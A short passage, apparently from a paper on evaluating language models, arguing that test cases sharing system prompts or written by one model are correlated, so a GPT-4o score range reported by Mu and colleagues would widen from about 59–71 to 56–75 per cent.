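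The same problem affects existing tests. Mu and colleagues give a 95 per cent range of 59.0 to 71.1 per cent for GPT-4o's score on their handwritten cases, which is about what 239 independent cases would produce. But those cases share only 14 system prompts, with about 17 cases per prompt. If ρ were 0.1 there too, they would be equivalent to about 92 independent cases, and the range would widen to roughly 56 to 75 per cent.

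Five hundred instructions written by one language model may differ in wording but share patterns typical of that model, so in this respect they are closer to the work of one author than of 500. Researchers could use several models from different companies, but results from a handful would support conclusions only about those models.
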